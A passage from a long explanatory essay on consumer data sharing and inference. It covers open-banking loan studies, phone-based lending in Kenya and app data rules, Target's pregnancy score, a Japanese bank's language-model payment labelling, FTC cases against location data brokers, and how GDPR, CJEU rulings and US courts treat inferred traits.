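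Open banking also lets customers choose whether their bank shares their transactions with another company. In *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing*, Nam studied 2.3 million applications to Auxmoney, a German online lender, from 2018 to 2022. Applicants could share their last four months of bank transactions, and the lender told them that this might help or hurt their application. On average 8% shared, and the rate rose from 4% in 2018 to about 15% in 2021.

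Applicants with the worst credit scores were about 30% more likely to share than those with the best. Nam attributes this to credit scores being least precise at the bottom, so a reliable person with a bad score has the most to gain from sharing. Women were 5% less likely to share than men, whereas in the Amazon experiment they were more likely to. Tang's questions also put off women more than men. A group's willingness to share evidently depends on who is asking and for what purpose.

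Nam matched people who shared with similar applicants who did not:

| Credit score | Approval rate | Interest rate | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best (A–D) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points | −1.7 points |
| Good (E–G) | +8.5 | −2.1 | −2.3 |
| Poor (H–K) | +11.7 | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Worst (L–M) | +3.8 | −0.6 | too few loans |

Sharing benefited every group on average. Among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, those who had shared defaulted about as often as the others, which suggests that the lender used the data to judge risk rather than to find out who would accept a higher rate. But people decide to share partly because they expect their bank statements to look good, so the table doesn't show what would happen to the people who refused if they shared.

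Refusing to share slightly lowered a borrower's chance of approval. The penalty is small partly because so few people share. In the best score group, borrowers who shared defaulted 1.7 points less often than those who refused. If 8% share, the default rate among those who refuse is only 0.14 points above the group's average. If 80% shared and the gap stayed the same, it would be 1.4 points above, and a lender would have more reason to penalize refusal. This is a partial version of the unravelling that Milgrom and Peppet describe.

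Economists disagree about whether customers gain overall from sharing their data. *Open banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2023) presents a model in which sharing can leave all borrowers worse off if it gives new lenders so large an advantage over banks that competition weakens. In the model in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2024), everyone gains when companies use the data for financial advice, but the result is less clear when they use it for credit.

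Some lenders now offer borrowers a discount for consenting to share their data. Finextra's *Shawbrook offers lending discount for consumers sharing Open Banking data* reports that the British bank Shawbrook takes one percentage point off the annual rate for any eligible borrower who shares their transactions, and Finder's *Lenders that use Open Banking 2026* still lists the offer. The discount doesn't depend on what the transactions reveal. An eligible borrower with a £5,000 balance who keeps them private pays about £50 more a year.

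## Predictions in use by lenders, banks and data brokers

Shawbrook's borrowers at least know that the bank wants their transactions, because it pays them for access. Most people scored by companies get no such offer, and outsiders know little about the scores. Engineers' papers about their own systems usually explain how the systems work but not how often they are wrong about real customers. Regulators' complaints describe the conduct they object to, but if the company settles, no court tests the allegations.

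### Phone-based loans since M-Shwari

Kenya's largest phone company, Safaricom, and a commercial bank launched M-Shwari in 2012. Customers applied for loans on their phones, and if the bank accepted them, the money arrived in their mobile money accounts. The fee was 7.5% for 30 days, or about 91% a year. Björkegren and Grissen call M-Shwari the first digital credit product and write that it scored applicants with a simple rule based on their mobile money use. Applicants didn't have to give an app access to their records, because Safaricom already held them.

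More than 68 other digital credit products followed within a few years. By 2018, lenders had paid out over $2 billion in digital loans in Kenya, and 27% of the population had taken one. The $2 billion total is a poor guide to how much credit people gained, because it counts every repeat loan. A woman who borrows $20 every month and repays it adds $240 a year to the total, though she never has more than $20 in credit at a time. The total also doesn't show how much borrowers failed to repay.

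Björkegren and Grissen write that the later products score risk much as their own model does. Outsiders can't easily check this. Lenders have a good reason to keep their scoring rules secret, since participants in the Nairobi experiment changed their habits once they knew the rule.

Independent lending apps can't see a phone company's records, so they ask for permission to read data on borrowers' phones. Text messages are especially useful in Kenya, because the mobile money service confirms each payment by text. An app that reads those messages can reconstruct much of a borrower's payment history.

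### Limits on what lending apps may read

Some lenders also used borrowers' phone contacts to collect debts. When a borrower fell behind, they called or messaged her relatives, friends and employer. In September 2023, Kenya's data protection commissioner fined Mulla Pride, the company behind two lending apps, about 3 million shillings (roughly $20,000). The company had obtained people's names and numbers from third parties, and those people then received threatening calls and messages.

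Regulators and Google have responded with different limits:

| Who set the rule | Date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Central Bank of Kenya | March 2022 | Lenders may not use a borrower's phone book to message other people about a late payment |
| Reserve Bank of India | September 2022, kept in new directions in May 2025 | Apps may not read files, photos, contacts or call logs; they may use the camera, microphone and location once, at sign-up, with consent |
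| Nigeria's consumer protection commission | Registration from 2022, fuller regulations in July 2025 | Digital lenders need the commission's approval |
| Google Play, the main Android app store | May 2023 | Personal loan apps may not read photos, contacts or precise location |

In 2019, Google had already barred apps of all kinds from accessing call logs and text messages unless they needed them for their main function.

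The Indian rule is the strictest on phone data because a borrower can't waive it. The Indian lender described earlier read applicants' call logs with their permission, and the logs predicted repayment better than detailed financial reports did. The Reserve Bank now forbids this even with permission. The ban protects the applicant's contacts, who were never asked for permission, but a reliable borrower with no credit history loses one way to show that she is likely to repay. The narrower Kenyan rule forbids using contacts to chase a debt and leaves the use of phone data for scoring to general data protection law.

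None of these rules prevents a phone company from scoring its customers with its own records. Safaricom can see whom a customer called without requesting permission through Android. Banning apps from reading phone data therefore gives an advantage to companies that already hold the records, and their customers never see a permission request they could refuse.

### What is known about Target's pregnancy score

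The best-known case of a company inferring a sensitive trait from purchases rests on one article, which Charles Duhigg published in the New York Times Magazine in February 2012. His main source, Target statistician Andrew Pole, said his team had identified about 25 products, including unscented lotion and certain mineral supplements, that together let them give each shopper a pregnancy score and an estimated due date.

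People usually retell another part of the article, in which a man near Minneapolis complained to a store manager that Target was sending coupons for baby clothes to his daughter, who was still at school. When the manager phoned to apologise, the father said he had since learned that she was pregnant. Duhigg attributes the story to an employee who took part in the conversation, without naming the employee, the father or the daughter. Nobody has publicly confirmed it. When Duhigg sent Target a summary of his reporting, the company replied that almost all of it was inaccurate but wouldn't identify the errors.

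Pole's account is good evidence that Target built a score, since he worked on it. The story of the father is weak evidence that the score was accurate, even if every detail is true. Few shoppers are pregnant at any one time, so even a good score can flag more women who aren't pregnant than women who are. These mistakes go unreported because the women just throw away the irrelevant coupons. Duhigg gives no error rate, and his article doesn't establish that the daughter's coupons came from the score.

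An executive also told Duhigg that some women had reacted badly, so Target began mixing the baby coupons with advertisements for unrelated products to make the choice look random. If that is right, Target responded to their discomfort by making the inference harder to notice, and therefore harder to object to.

### A Japanese bank that labels payments

In *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"*, Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito (2026) describe a system now running at an unnamed major Japanese bank. They work for CyberAgent, a Tokyo internet and advertising company. Bank staff used to read individual customers' transactions and write short descriptions of them for marketing, which was too slow to cover more than a few selected audiences. The new system covers tens of millions of customers.

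A bank could automate the job by giving a language model each customer's transactions and asking for a description. The researchers estimate that this would cost between a tenth of a cent and one cent per customer, or $10,000 to $100,000 for one pass over all the bank's customers. The bank would have to repeat the process as new transactions came in. The model would also describe similar customers in different words, making the descriptions hard to search or compare.

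The system instead asks the model what a payment means. Each pattern consists of the other party's name and the direction of the money. First, the software works out which company is behind the abbreviated name on the bank record, using a business register and web searches, and discards names that could belong to several companies. The model then lists the kinds of people likely to have such a payment. For each description it estimates, from 0 to 1, how common that kind of person is among those who share the pattern. For a firm that offers housekeeping, babysitting and care for older people, the top answers were:

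| Direction | Description | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays the firm | Busy parent in a two-income household, using babysitting and housekeeping | 0.45 |
| Customer pays the firm | Person or family getting help with the care of an older relative | 0.25 |
| Firm pays the customer | Field worker or professional employed by the firm | 0.50 |
| Firm pays the customer | Freelancer doing similar work | 0.25 |

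Finally, the software groups similar descriptions into about 149 tags and attaches each tag to every customer with a matching payment. About 50,000 patterns are enough, because millions of people pay the same companies. This costs roughly 1/300 as much as the customer-by-customer method.

After the software discards ambiguous names, the patterns cover 82.6% of transactions. Customers average about five transactions in six months, so Mitsuhashi and colleagues calculate that more than 99.9% of them have at least one match. Nearly every customer gets a label, but the 99.9% figure is calculated as if everyone made the average number of transactions. If a tenth of customers made only one, about 1.7% of all customers would go unmatched for that reason alone.

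Unlike Target, the bank didn't need a few customers to disclose their traits first, because the language model relies on general knowledge. The bank also didn't need to be sure of its guesses. According to the model, the first description in the table is more likely wrong than right, and the researchers don't claim that the model's estimates are accurate probabilities.

The researchers treat privacy as a decision about what to infer. They left sexual orientation out of the general design's list of attributes. The bank's version has seven fixed attributes, which concern work, study, retirement, children and education. But the model also writes free descriptions that go well beyond this list. The bank's tags cover medical care and life events, and the paper gives payments to a maternity clinic as an example of what staff never had time to interpret. Staff can search for customers by typing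 any description. Leaving a trait off the list therefore does little to prevent its inference unless someone also checks the free descriptions, and the paper describes no such check for health.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues write that consent is a matter for the bank's existing customer agreements, which they don't quote. The model runs on the bank's own computers, so transaction records stay within the bank. This guards against leaks but doesn't limit what the bank itself infers. The researchers assign responsibility for discriminatory advertising to whoever decides how to use the labels.

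They tested accuracy only on the American volunteers whose Amazon purchases Berke and colleagues had studied. The average AUC across ten traits was 0.61, the same as when the model read each person's full purchase history. The AUC was 0.78 for a recent pregnancy and 0.71 for wheelchair use, but 0.62 for diabetes, 0.53 for smoking and 0.52 for losing a job. Berke and colleagues got 0.73 for smoking with a model trained on volunteers' answers, though the two tests used somewhat different groups of people. General knowledge seems to work when a trait requires particular products and to fail when purchases are only weakly related to the trait. The paper includes no test of whether the labels are correct for the bank's own customers. It charts how often people with each label clicked on advertisements, with noise added for confidentiality, but a click doesn't show that a person has the trait.

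### How consent to one app reaches a chain of buyers

Data brokers buy, combine and sell data about people they have no direct dealings with. *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* (Scaturro and Zenda, 2026), an article from the American newsroom KFF Health News, describes Chris McQueen, a leukaemia patient in San Diego. Advertisements for juice cleanses and Mexican cancer clinics appeared on McQueen's phone during visits to the oncologist and continued after treatment ended. Patients like McQueen blame brokers who track their phones. That is plausible, but the article doesn't trace any of the advertisements to location data, and a cancer patient's web searches could produce the same ones. American medical privacy law doesn't cover the location of a phone in a hospital.

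In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, accused the data broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel of unfair practices. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc., and Venntel, Inc.*, the broker claimed to process over 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices. Each signal was precise to about a metre and came with an advertising ID, a code that the phone's operating system assigns to the device.

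Gravy bought this data from suppliers, some of whom had bought it from others, and collected none of it directly from phone users. One supplier's sample came from an app that promised users cash and asked them to share their location to see nearby shops and offers. A user who agreed had allowed the app to show her offers, but her location could then go from the supplier to Gravy, then to Venntel, and then to government contractors.

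Gravy asked its suppliers how they obtained consent, and some of the answers should have stopped the purchase:

| What the supplier told Gravy | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Sample prompt from the cash-back app | Any mention of brokers, advertising profiles or government buyers |
| A description of the consent it required from Europeans | Anything about Americans |
| Apps collect consent wherever the rules require it | Which rules, and where |
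| Users agreed to marketing, ad targeting, modelling and analytics | Government use |
| Users agreed to transfers to named companies | Gravy, which knew it wasn't one of them |

The FTC alleges that Gravy kept using data from suppliers like these, and that Venntel made no checks of its own. Each company in the chain relied on the one before it, so a buyer at the end had a contract stating that users had consented but little evidence that they had.

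Gravy also sold what it inferred. It offered more than 1,100 "audience segments", which were lists of phones whose owners supposedly shared a trait. It had put over 250 million advertising IDs into at least one segment. "New Parents/Expecting" included people who went to birthing classes, and "Likely Republican Voter" included people who attended Republican events. Gravy made one customer a list of phones present at breast cancer events, and made another a list of phones at particular churches, with the dates of each visit. A buyer could also request every segment attached to a single phone.

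These inferences require only a map and a date, not a statistical model, and they can be wrong. Someone at a breast cancer event may be a patient, a patient's sister or a caterer. A mistaken label can stay attached to a phone as its data is resold, and the owner can't correct it if she doesn't know the broker exists.

Brokers can also skip the app's consent request. When an app has space for an advertisement, an exchange sends details of the phone to companies that might bid for the space, including the advertising ID and, if location sharing is on, the precise position. The FTC's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes how Mobilewalla, a data broker, kept these details even when it lost the auction. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, cited an estimate that such systems broadcast an average American internet user's activity 747 times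 a day. Mobilewalla also bought data from suppliers that collected it through thousands of apps, and typically read the disclosures of three to five apps per supplier. Its segments included pregnant women and Hispanic churchgoers.

### What the FTC's orders changed

The FTC has brought five main cases over the sale of phone locations:

| Broker | Stage of the order | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| X-Mode, now Outlogic | Final, April 2024 | No sale or use of data on visits to sensitive places |
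| InMarket | Final, May 2024 | No sale of location data; reminders to app users every six months that it collects their location |
| Gravy Analytics and Venntel | Final, January 2025 | No sale or use of data on sensitive places; a record of each person's consent |
| Mobilewalla | Final, January 2025 | The same ban; no keeping of auction data for other purposes |
| Kochava | Proposed May 2026 | No sale of data on sensitive places without express consent, and only for a service the person requested |

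Kochava fought the FTC's case for almost four years. A judge dismissed the first complaint in 2023 but let an amended one go ahead in February 2024 (Proskauer, *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat*, 2026). He accepted that an invasion of privacy can itself be the injury that consumer law requires. The FTC filed the settlement in May 2026 after a 2–0 vote, and it will bind Kochava once the judge signs it.

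The 20-year orders against Gravy and Mobilewalla require each broker to check that its suppliers obtained consent, stop using data that lacks it, and give people a simple way to withdraw it. The Mobilewalla order covers only locations precise to within a radius of 1,850 feet, an area of about one square kilometre. Many phone towers serve a larger area, so their records can fall outside the order, yet a few points from tower records are enough to single out most people. According to the FTC's *Gravy Analytics, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024), the ban on using data about sensitive places exempts national security work by federal agencies, so agencies that buy through Venntel can still receive the data for that work.

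The complaint against Gravy treated the sale of inferred traits as a separate offence. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman the following month, agreed that selling precise location data without informed consent is unfair. But he rejected the separate charge, arguing that the law doesn't restrict what someone may infer from lawfully obtained data.

The Kochava order is closer to his view. In Notice & Comment's *FTC’s Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, three former federal officials write that X-Mode may not sell or use data on sensitive places, while Kochava is barred only from selling or disclosing it. Kochava could therefore still use clinic visits to decide which advertisements or prices someone sees. The new list of sensitive places also leaves out prisons, union offices and services for immigrants. The former officials write that it drops schools and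 childcare too, but the text they quote includes both. The order runs for 10 years, half as long as those against Gravy and Mobilewalla.

Each order binds only the company that signed it. The Gilmer Mirror (2026), a Texas newspaper that reprinted the KFF article, lists six states that have banned the sale of precise location data: Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland, New Jersey, Oregon and Virginia. California's governor vetoed a similar bill in September 2026, calling it "a step too far". California already gives people the right to see and delete what brokers hold about them, but a Stanford study cited in the article found that only 9% of brokers comply. Those that do comply act only on request, and few of the people in Gravy's files would have known to send it one.

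## What data protection law says about inferred traits

Privacy statutes, unlike the FTC's orders, bind whole industries. But most of them govern data that people provide, and people don't provide the traits that are predicted about them. In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, the American law professor Daniel Solove (2026) argues that predictions therefore defeat these statutes in two ways.

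Most privacy laws require notice and consent, meaning that a company must tell people what data it collects and let them agree or refuse. A customer agrees to the collection of the data listed in the notice, and the company then infers something the notice didn't mention. Target's customers thought they were only telling the shop that they had bought soap and lotion. Solove writes that once companies can make such inferences, the notion that people control the data they share is "a complete farce".

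Many laws protect special-category data, such as facts about health, religion and politics, more strictly than other personal data. But companies can often infer these facts from ordinary records. If the strict rules cover only data that state a trait outright, a company can avoid them by predicting the trait instead. Extending the rules to every record from which someone could infer a trait would cover nearly all records, and supermarkets would need special permission to keep receipts.

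Solove somewhat overstates how well such predictions work. He writes that Facebook likes revealed people's race correctly 95% of the time, their political party 85% of the time and their drug use 65% of the time. The 2013 study behind these numbers reported AUCs, not shares of correct guesses, and an AUC of 0.65 is less than a third of the way from chance (0.5) to a perfect ranking (1). His point about consent still holds, because customers haven't agreed to wrong guesses either, but his point about special categories is slightly weaker, because a receipt that barely changes the odds of an illness doesn't reveal much.

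### What the GDPR has besides consent

The GDPR requires opt-in, as Solove says, but only from companies that rely on consent, which is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. A phone company that predicts its customers' incomes on the ground of legitimate interests does not claim that they agreed, so the argument that their consent would be meaningless does not apply to the company. Whether it faces other limits depends on the rest of the regulation.

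The GDPR deals with prediction directly. Its definition of profiling includes automated processing that predicts a person's economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. A predicted income attached to an identifiable customer is personal data about her, and these rules then apply whichever ground the company chose:

| Rule | Effect on a predicted income |
|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | The company may use billing records for income scoring only if the new purpose is compatible with billing, the customer consents or a statute allows it |
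| Data minimisation | The company may use only the records it needs for its purpose |
| Access | The customer can demand a copy of the prediction |
| Rectification | She can demand that the company correct a wrong one |
| Objection | She can stop its use for marketing outright, and can stop other uses based on legitimate interests unless the company has compelling reasons |
| Automated decisions | With some exceptions, the company may not let a machine alone make a decision that seriously affects her |

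Most of these rights help only a customer who suspects that the prediction exists. Rectification is also hard to use, because if a model gives an employed woman a 17% chance of being unemployed, the estimate may be a correct reading of her records. She can tell the company that she has a job, but only by disclosing a fact she had kept to herself. The right to take one's data to another company is narrower still, since it covers only data that the customer provided, such as her call log, and not the score.

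The regulation also covers a customer's records and the predictions about her much more fully than the model that links them. A model's weights usually don't describe any particular person, so a customer can't request a copy of them or object to them as data about her. She can ask a company to erase her records from the training sample, but that would barely change the model.

### When ordinary data count as sensitive

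The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), addressed Solove's second problem in the OT case in August 2022. Lithuanian law required the heads of bodies that received public money to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. The declarations named the person's spouse or partner. A Lithuanian court asked the CJEU whether publishing that name amounted to processing special-category data, because a reader could infer the person's sexual orientation from it.

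The GDPR's wording made this difficult because it restricts data "revealing" ethnic origin, politics, religion or union membership, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. "Revealing" easily covers traits a reader can deduce, while "concerning" suggests a more direct link. The judges treated both groups alike, because the regulation itself defines health data as data that "reveal" a person's state of health, and because a narrow reading would undermine the protection. They held that data which disclose sexual orientation indirectly, through "comparison or deduction", are special-category data.

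The same judgment touches on payment records, because the declarations listed every transaction above €3,000 in the past year. The judges found no strict need to publish that list systematically. They also noted that the subject of a transaction can reveal sensitive matters, and that combining such data gives a detailed picture of someone's private life.

The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Sensitive Data Under the CJEU's Spotlight*, reads this and later rulings to mean that the mere possibility of inferring a protected trait triggers the ban. In an October 2024 case about a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon, the Court held that customers' orders were health data even when the medicine needed no prescription and the buyer might have wanted it for someone else.

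It is unclear how far this reaches into phone and payment records, and the Court has set no numerical threshold for how likely an inference must be. The invented card payment at a pharmacy might have been for insulin or sunscreen. In the Amazon purchase histories, shower caps were a stronger sign of diabetes than needle boxes. If health data includes anything that changes the odds of an illness, a shop needs a special justification for recording the sale of a shower cap. But a company could estimate that a customer has a 50% chance of having diabetes and escape the strict rules if only near-certain deductions count.

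One solution would be to classify a record by how the company uses it, so that a shower cap purchase counts as health data only when somebody uses it to predict diabetes. Solove (2024) recommends a similar approach in *Data Is What Data Does*, where he proposes regulating by harm and risk and giving up the special categories. But the Court's next major ruling on the subject leaves little room for this approach.

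That ruling, *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), arose because Facebook's operator collected data about its users' visits to other websites and apps and linked them to their accounts. The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, considered this an abuse of market power. A German court asked whether such visits could be special-category data and which legal grounds could justify the practice. *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), gives the full answers. When a user visits a site that relates to a protected trait, such as a dating site for gay men, collecting, linking and using data about that visit is in principle forbidden if it can reveal the trait. The trait may belong to the user or to "any other natural person". If a daughter reads about her father's cancer on a patients' website, his illness has the same protection as hers would.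 The user does not make the visit public just by going to the site.

The law firm Fieldfisher notes in *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundekartellamt* that the company's purpose and the accuracy of the information are irrelevant to this test. A company therefore can't defend itself by saying it never meant to learn the trait or that it guessed wrong.

The Court also narrowed the grounds that don't depend on consent. An operator can rely on its contract only if the processing is "objectively indispensable" to the service the user signed up for. To rely on legitimate interests, it must have told users what the interest is, use no more data than is strictly necessary, and show that users' own interests don't outweigh it. According to Fieldfisher, the judges doubted that improving a product could justify processing on this scale, because users wouldn't expect it. A dominant company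 may still ask for consent, but it has to prove that users gave it freely.

A supermarket cannot rely on legitimate interests alone to predict illness or religion, because they are not among the exceptions to the GDPR's ban on processing special-category data. Explicit consent is the exception that would normally fit a shop. The GDPR therefore allows alternatives to consent for predicting income but relies largely on consent for the most sensitive traits, where Solove's criticism of consent is strongest.

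### Credit scores and the duty to explain them

The German company SCHUFA sells credit scores to lenders. According to Mondaq's *Revisiting the CJEU's ruling on CRA scoring and data retention*, an algorithm assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicts that she will behave as they do. After a lender refused a loan because of such a score, the applicant, known in the case as OQ, asked SCHUFA to explain the score and erase the data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

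In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR when a lender "draws strongly" on the score to make, carry out or end a contract. If only the lender's decision had counted, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions would not have covered the score. The lender couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA, which had calculated it, would have had no duty to explain it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out a second holding, that the rule is a ban in principle and applies even if the person never invokes it.

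Such a decision is still allowed if it is necessary for a contract, a statute permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. The law firm Michalsons reports that the case went back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German statute qualifies. The phrase "draws strongly" also leaves lenders some room. A lender that refuses everyone below a cut-off plainly draws strongly on the score, but one that treats a low score as a reason to look at other documents may not.

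This ruling restricts prediction more directly than the others because it applies to the predicted score as well as the records used to produce it. It doesn't cover a score used only to decide who sees an advertisement, unless the advertisement seriously affects people.

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what a company must tell someone harmed by a score. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She had a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court asked what that meant. The CJEU held that the company must explain, in a form she can understand, how it actually used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula is not enough, but it may be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the outcome. If the company claims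 that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

For a customer, this right is more useful than a privacy notice, since she could learn from the explanation which habit counted against her. Lenders can fairly object that borrowers who know the rule will change their habits to suit it, as participants did in the Nairobi experiment. But an explanation of one refusal reveals less than a full list of weights. The explanation also comes too late for some customers, since a woman who learns that she should have made more calls last winter can't make them now.

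Under the EU's AI Act, AI systems that score people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Their makers must manage risks, check the quality of the training data and allow for human oversight, and many lenders must assess how a system would affect people's rights before using it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

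The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states were to apply from 20 November 2026, limits which data lenders may use. A lender must judge applicants on relevant and accurate information about their income, spending and other economic circumstances. It may not use special-category data or take information from social networks. Features such as the regularity of someone's phone calls would be hard to justify under this standard, however well they predict repayment. When a lender processes an application automatically, the applicant can ask for an explanation and a human review.

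The OT ruling makes the ban on special-category data hard to apply to bank records. The transactions that some Auxmoney applicants shared could easily include a pharmacy purchase, a church donation or a trade union fee. On the broad reading of OT, a lender could hardly look at a bank statement, though bank statements are the best evidence of income and spending that most people have. Lenders could remove the sensitive payments before scoring, but to identify them they would have to make the deductions that the law restricts.

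### Identifiable to whom

Data protection law applies only to data about identifiable people. Under the GDPR, a person is identifiable if anyone is reasonably likely to use the means available to identify them, given the cost, time and technology involved. Whether a person is identifiable can therefore change as identification gets easier, as the Swiss test of AI agents suggests.

*EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned whose means of identifying people count when deciding whether data is personal. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, objected that the Board's privacy notice hadn't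 mentioned Deloitte. The Board answered that Deloitte could not identify anybody, so the comments were not personal data once Deloitte had them.

The CJEU ruled that coded data are not personal data for everyone who holds them, and that a recipient with no realistic way to identify the people may fall outside the law. But the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and it depends on whether that organisation can identify them. The Board had the key to the code, so it should have told people that Deloitte might receive their data.

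If a phone company sends coded call records to a scoring firm, it has to tell its customers. If the firm cannot identify anyone, it may be free to learn from the records how calls relate to income. The GDPR applies again once the phone company uses the resulting rule on its own customers. But the firm would find it hard to show that it cannot identify anyone, because a few known times and places are enough to single out most people in call records.

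In November 2025 the Commission proposed writing this relative test into the GDPR, as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposed definition, data would also not become personal for one company merely because a later recipient could identify the people in them. If a broker passed coded traces along a chain of companies and only the last buyer could identify anyone, the GDPR would not cover the earlier companies' handling of those traces. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. The package would also ease the rule on automated decisions by making clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

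A leaked earlier draft went further by limiting special protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, which would have undone the OT ruling. The Commission dropped this limit before publishing the proposal.

### Police, carriers and the American states

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, but its Supreme Court has recently had to decide what agreeing to data collection means. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant requiring Google to hand over location records for phones within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied coded records for 19 devices, then more detail on nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

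The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, but under the third-party doctrine it does not protect information someone voluntarily gives to a company. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. The government argued that Chatrie had given Google a record of his movements in the same way, since he had switched on Location History, which only about a third of account holders use.

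In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, looked at how people come to switch on Google's location logging. Google prompts them repeatedly and warns Android users that their devices won't "work correctly" without it. The prompt doesn't mention that Google will log their position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, or that the police might obtain the log. She added that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something, so opting in can't mean giving up protection against the government.

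The ruling treats a click as weak evidence of what a person accepted, which is close to Solove's view of consent. But it restricts the police, not companies, and it leaves open whether this particular warrant was valid. It also repeats the Court's earlier view that location is "qualitatively different" from phone numbers and bank records, which therefore keep their weaker protection. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, asked why location shared with Google doesn't count as truly shared when bank records do.

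The research on inference supports his question, since Mayer and Mutchler deduced a heart condition from a call log. Kagan's distinction is stronger if it rests on how hard phones are to avoid rather than on how little the other records reveal, but few people can avoid having a bank account either.

Since July 2025, Google has stored Location History on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants.

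A second ruling concerned AT&T and Verizon, which until 2019 sold their customers' locations through intermediaries to businesses such as roadside assistance services. One buyer, Securus, offered a location-finding service to police officers, who were supposed to upload a warrant or similar authorisation. After news reports of security breaches, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, set penalties of about $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon. According to The Record, a security news site, the agency complained that each carrier tried to shift its duty to obtain consent onto the recipients of the data.

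The carriers argued that only a jury could impose such a penalty. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected this because an FCC order creates no duty to pay. That makes the penalties weaker than they look. If a carrier ignores an order, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and the government must then prove its case to a jury from the beginning. AT&T and Verizon had already paid, but the next carrier may prefer to wait for a lawsuit.

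T-Mobile (2026), which also sold location data, asked the justices in June to consider narrower questions. The law behind the fines protects data about the "destination, location, and amount of use" of a phone service only if the carrier has it "solely by virtue of" its relationship with the customer. T-Mobile interprets the protected service as voice calls. Under that reading, the law would not cover most of what a smartphone does, including most of the signals that show where it is.

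State laws go further in regulating inferences, so the campaigner Nicholas Stewart is too sweeping when he says, in an article by the state government news site StateScoop, that privacy law governs what people share and what companies sell but not what companies infer. California's definition of personal information includes inferences that a company draws to build a profile of someone, and in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can see them on request. According to IAPP's *Privacy by proxy*, Colorado requires companies to delete "sensitive data inferences", such as a religion deduced from a phone's visits to a mosque, within hours unless an exception such as consent applies. Since October 2025, Maryland has banned the sale of sensitive data even with the person's consent.

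Maryland's ban avoids the problem of meaningless consent, but the state still has to decide which data reveal a sensitive trait. IAPP also notes that a company may learn about someone only through a friend's data, and then has no way to notify that person or verify a request from them. The *Meta* ruling protects such people in principle, but they are the least likely to learn that a company has inferred anything about them.

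### Limits that apply whatever someone agreed to

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a more general remedy in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that EU law protects inferences less than the data people provide. In 2014 the CJEU held that a legal analysis in an immigrant's file was not personal data, though the facts it relied on were. In 2017 it ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam script were personal data, but that candidates could not use data protection law to reopen the marking.

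"A Right to Reasonable Inferences", a 2019 paper by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, proposes that companies should have to justify a high-risk inference before making it. A company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, explain why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and show that the data and method are accurate enough. People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable.

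In the earlier hypothetical example about unemployment, the third test would probably let the advertiser, but not the lender, use the list. The company has to produce its error rates before it acts, so the protection doesn't depend on a customer finding out about the score and complaining.

Critics of such a right can fairly say that "reasonable" is vague. Advertisements and loans would need different limits on error, so a regulator would have to set the standard for each use. It would also have to consider what a company would do without the model. For instance, if it banned the South American phone model for making too many mistakes, the lender would go back to credit bureau data, which predicted repayment even less well.

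Bans on particular data are clearer, and several already exist. India, for example, bars lending apps from reading call logs. On the same day as its SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that credit bureaus may not keep a record of someone's discharge from insolvency for longer than the public register does. Germany's register keeps these records for six months, while SCHUFA had kept them for three years.

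Bans like these can deny people without a credit history the chance of a loan. Whether protection from an intrusive inference justifies that depends partly on whether the loans help them, which the repayment studies can't show.

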